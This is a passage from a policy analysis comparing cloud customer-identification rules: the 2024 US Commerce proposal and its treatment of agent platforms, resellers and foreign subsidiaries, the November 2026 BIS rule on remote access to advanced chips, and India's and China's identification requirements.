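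Even if every seller had a program, investigators who started with the server would need a usable record from each of three sellers in three countries to reach the Singapore company. If each seller had a 90 percent chance of producing one, independently of the others, the investigators would succeed about 73 percent of the time.

### When a platform for agents becomes a reseller

Under the proposal, a platform that rents servers for its users' agents is a reseller if it passes on an infrastructure product. The definition of such a product includes free trials and requires that users get processing, storage, networking or something similar, and be able to run software that is "not predefined".

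A service whose agent answers a clinic's email probably isn't a reseller, because the clinic can't run anything else on the servers the service rents. A coding tool that gives each user's agent a virtual machine probably is a reseller, because the agent can install and run whatever it writes on that machine. The user may never type a command, but can have the machine run almost any program by asking the agent.

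The company behind the coding tool could object that its agent, not the user, deploys the software. That argument is reasonable if the agent performs only a fixed set of tasks, but much weaker if it does whatever the user asks, because the user then has nearly the same use of the machine as a customer who rents it directly. Some companies responding to Commerce's first request for comment, in 2021, wanted the rule to exclude cloud services built on top of basic infrastructure. Commerce asked again in 2024 which services its definition covers, so it is not yet clear whether platforms like this one are covered.

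Stripe isn't a reseller of Cloudflare's services, because the user becomes Cloudflare's own customer and Stripe only vouches for the user's identity. The service that starts servers at Vultr and DigitalOcean for agents that pay in stablecoins does look like an ordinary reseller. The proposal would make it collect its foreign customers' names.

A company might become a reseller by accident. The Modal customer whose application the Hugging Face attackers used was in effect giving strangers free computing to run their own programs. But a reseller account is one "established" to supply computing to others, so whether this customer's account qualifies may depend on what the customer intended. If a company's agent had built and published such an application without being asked, it would be hard to say that the company had any intention.

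### Sales through foreign subsidiaries

Commerce proposed that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as a provider. Commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond Order 13984. The proposal would still cover a foreign branch, which is part of the same legal entity as the American company.

This distinction could exempt a large share of foreign customers from the checks. Under AWS's customer agreement, for example, a company in Lisbon contracts with a Luxembourg subsidiary rather than the American parent. The Lisbon company would have no contract with an American provider, so the main identification duty wouldn't apply to it.

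Commerce could plausibly reply that the subsidiary is a foreign reseller of its parent's servers, because the draft defines an American infrastructure product to include any that a US person owns. But the duty to check the Lisbon company would then depend on the reseller provisions, which have lost their legal basis. Without them, the American parent would have to identify only its own subsidiary.

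This may be a bigger gap than the exemption for Americans, since it leaves out foreign customers, whom Commerce wrote the rule to cover. Commerce could close the gap by treating sales through subsidiaries that a provider controls as the provider's own, but it would have to answer the commenters' argument about the order's limits.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Commerce has since introduced a different kind of customer check through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the agency collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National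 Security Council wrote the rule.

The new rule's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce used to skip the usual notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The act doesn't need yearly renewal, unlike the emergency behind the 2024 proposal, so the new rule would survive if that emergency lapsed.

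The rule addresses a gap between buying chips and renting them. A Chinese company needs an American license to buy an advanced AI chip, but it could rent the same chip in, say, Malaysia without one. This is because the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing over the internet, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

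The new rule narrows that position by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A supplier needs a license to export advanced chips, or to move them within or between foreign countries, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries, including China, that are under an American arms embargo.

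"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked" data centers, which share work and copy data among themselves, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings.

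A data center that has already bought its chips can also need a license if it later starts serving these companies above the threshold. Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because somebody might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Singapore scheduling company could still rent servers in the United States, since that doesn't involve shipping chips to Singapore.

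### Whether data centers must identify their users

The rule does require data centers to look into who their customers are. Its summary calls for "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. But this is part of complying with the license requirement, not a general identification program. The summary doesn't include a minimum list of information like the one in section 7.302, or require passport checks or phone calls.

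How far a data center operator has to look depends largely on how the law defines "knowledge". Under export law, a company knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and authorities can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. The 2024 proposal uses this definition. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that rents 1,000 chips to a reseller has a strong reason to ask who the reseller's customers are, but much less reason to identify every person who uses the chips.

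Commerce has been more explicit about customer checks in its chip export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirements for shipments to China and Macau include know-your-customer procedures that the recipient uses to prevent unauthorized remote access.

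### Headquarters and identity compared

The November rule looks at where a customer's company group has its headquarters, while the 2024 proposal looks at whether the customer and its individual owners are US persons. The two tests give quite different results:

| Account | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company rents forty ordinary servers from an American provider | The provider must identify it | No effect |
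| The Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company with no large individual owner rents 800 H100s in Malaysia | Possibly exempt, even if the seller is American | License needed |
| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Malaysia from a Malaysian firm | No effect, because the seller isn't American | License needed |
| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Oregon from an American provider | The provider must identify it | Probably no effect, because the chips never left the United States |

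The November rule's headquarters test is better at identifying the company behind a subsidiary because it checks the ultimate parent. The proposal counts only individuals as beneficial owners, so checks on a large Chinese company with many small shareholders might not identify anyone. But the November rule doesn't cover ordinary servers, and someone could attack a hospital without using 760 advanced chips.

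Neither test depends on who or what operates the account. If the Chinese company replaced its engineers with an agent, its headquarters and owners would stay the same.

The November rule does help with accounts run by agents in one way, because it covers computing that a data center provides "to or for" a company. Suppose the Chinese company's agent rents 800 H100s in Malaysia in the name of a small Singapore firm owned by someone else. The Singapore firm would be the customer under the 2024 definition, but the computing would still be "for" the Chinese company under the November rule. The data center would have to know this, though, and the agent's credential or instructions might be the only evidence.

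### India's directions for cloud and VPN providers

India already requires cloud providers to identify all their customers, not just foreign ones. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued directions on 28 April 2022 that cover data centers, cloud providers, sellers of virtual private servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's internet address. They must record:

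- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
- the dates of the rental and the internet addresses the customer receives or uses
- the email address, internet address and time of sign-up
- the purpose of the rental
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two in the American proposal. The ownership requirement has no 25 percent threshold, so a provider could reasonably expect the file to name all six equal shareholders of the company. A provider could also compare the customer's stated purpose with later activity, as Egan and Heim wanted. But the directions don't specify how to validate a name, and an agent could supply everything on the list from its company's records.

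The directions don't mention AI agents. AI appears in an annex of incidents that organizations must report, but only as the target of an attack.

VPN services reacted most strongly, since many of them promise not to keep records of their users. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in the summer of 2022, and Proton VPN followed in September, while the large cloud companies stayed. Several of the VPN services kept offering Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries, such as Singapore. Eleven industry associations, including BSA, also complained to CERT-In, though largely about a separate duty to report incidents within six hours. CERT-In gave providers until 25 September 2022 to set up validation but kept the list.

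This lends some support to American critics' prediction that identity rules would drive business abroad, although here mainly privacy services left. It also shows how easily a service can move its servers out of a country and still keep its customers in that country.

There is little evidence about whether the directions have reduced abuse. CERT-In recorded about 1.39 million incidents in 2022 and 2.04 million in 2024, but the directions also required organizations to report more incidents. A fair test would compare how often investigators found the person behind a rented server before and after the change, but the Indian government doesn't seem to have published those figures.

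### China's real-name rules

China's rules are stricter still. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires companies that provide internet access, domain names and certain other services to obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't give them. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, explicitly applies the same duty to cloud services, server hosting and content delivery. Neither law exempts customers by nationality.

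The laws require "real identity information" but do not specify which documents or numbers qualify. In practice, individuals use a national identity number or passport, and companies use a business license. AWS sells cloud services in mainland China through two local companies, and a customer needs a Chinese business license to open an account.

Anyone who puts a public website on a mainland server must also file details with the authorities, including the name, identity document and telephone number of a person responsible for the site. This is the closest precedent for requiring a named contact for every cloud account. The precedent is limited because the named person doesn't have to show that they can stop whatever runs the site.

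The identity duties don't mention agents. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, but it covers research, ethics and risk supervision. An agent could rent a server with its company's license, and the provider would have a complete file on the company.

Cloud providers in China had little choice but to comply because they need government permission to operate. Some users have got around the rules by buying or borrowing accounts that someone else had verified. The 2022 law therefore forbids people to illegally sell, rent or lend their internet accounts, or to help others pass a real-name check. This ban is evidence of a market in verified accounts, but it does not show how large that market is.

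The same law requires providers to verify an account again if monitoring suggests that it is involved in fraud. A second check could catch an agent using a borrowed account if the registered owner had to appear in person or on camera.
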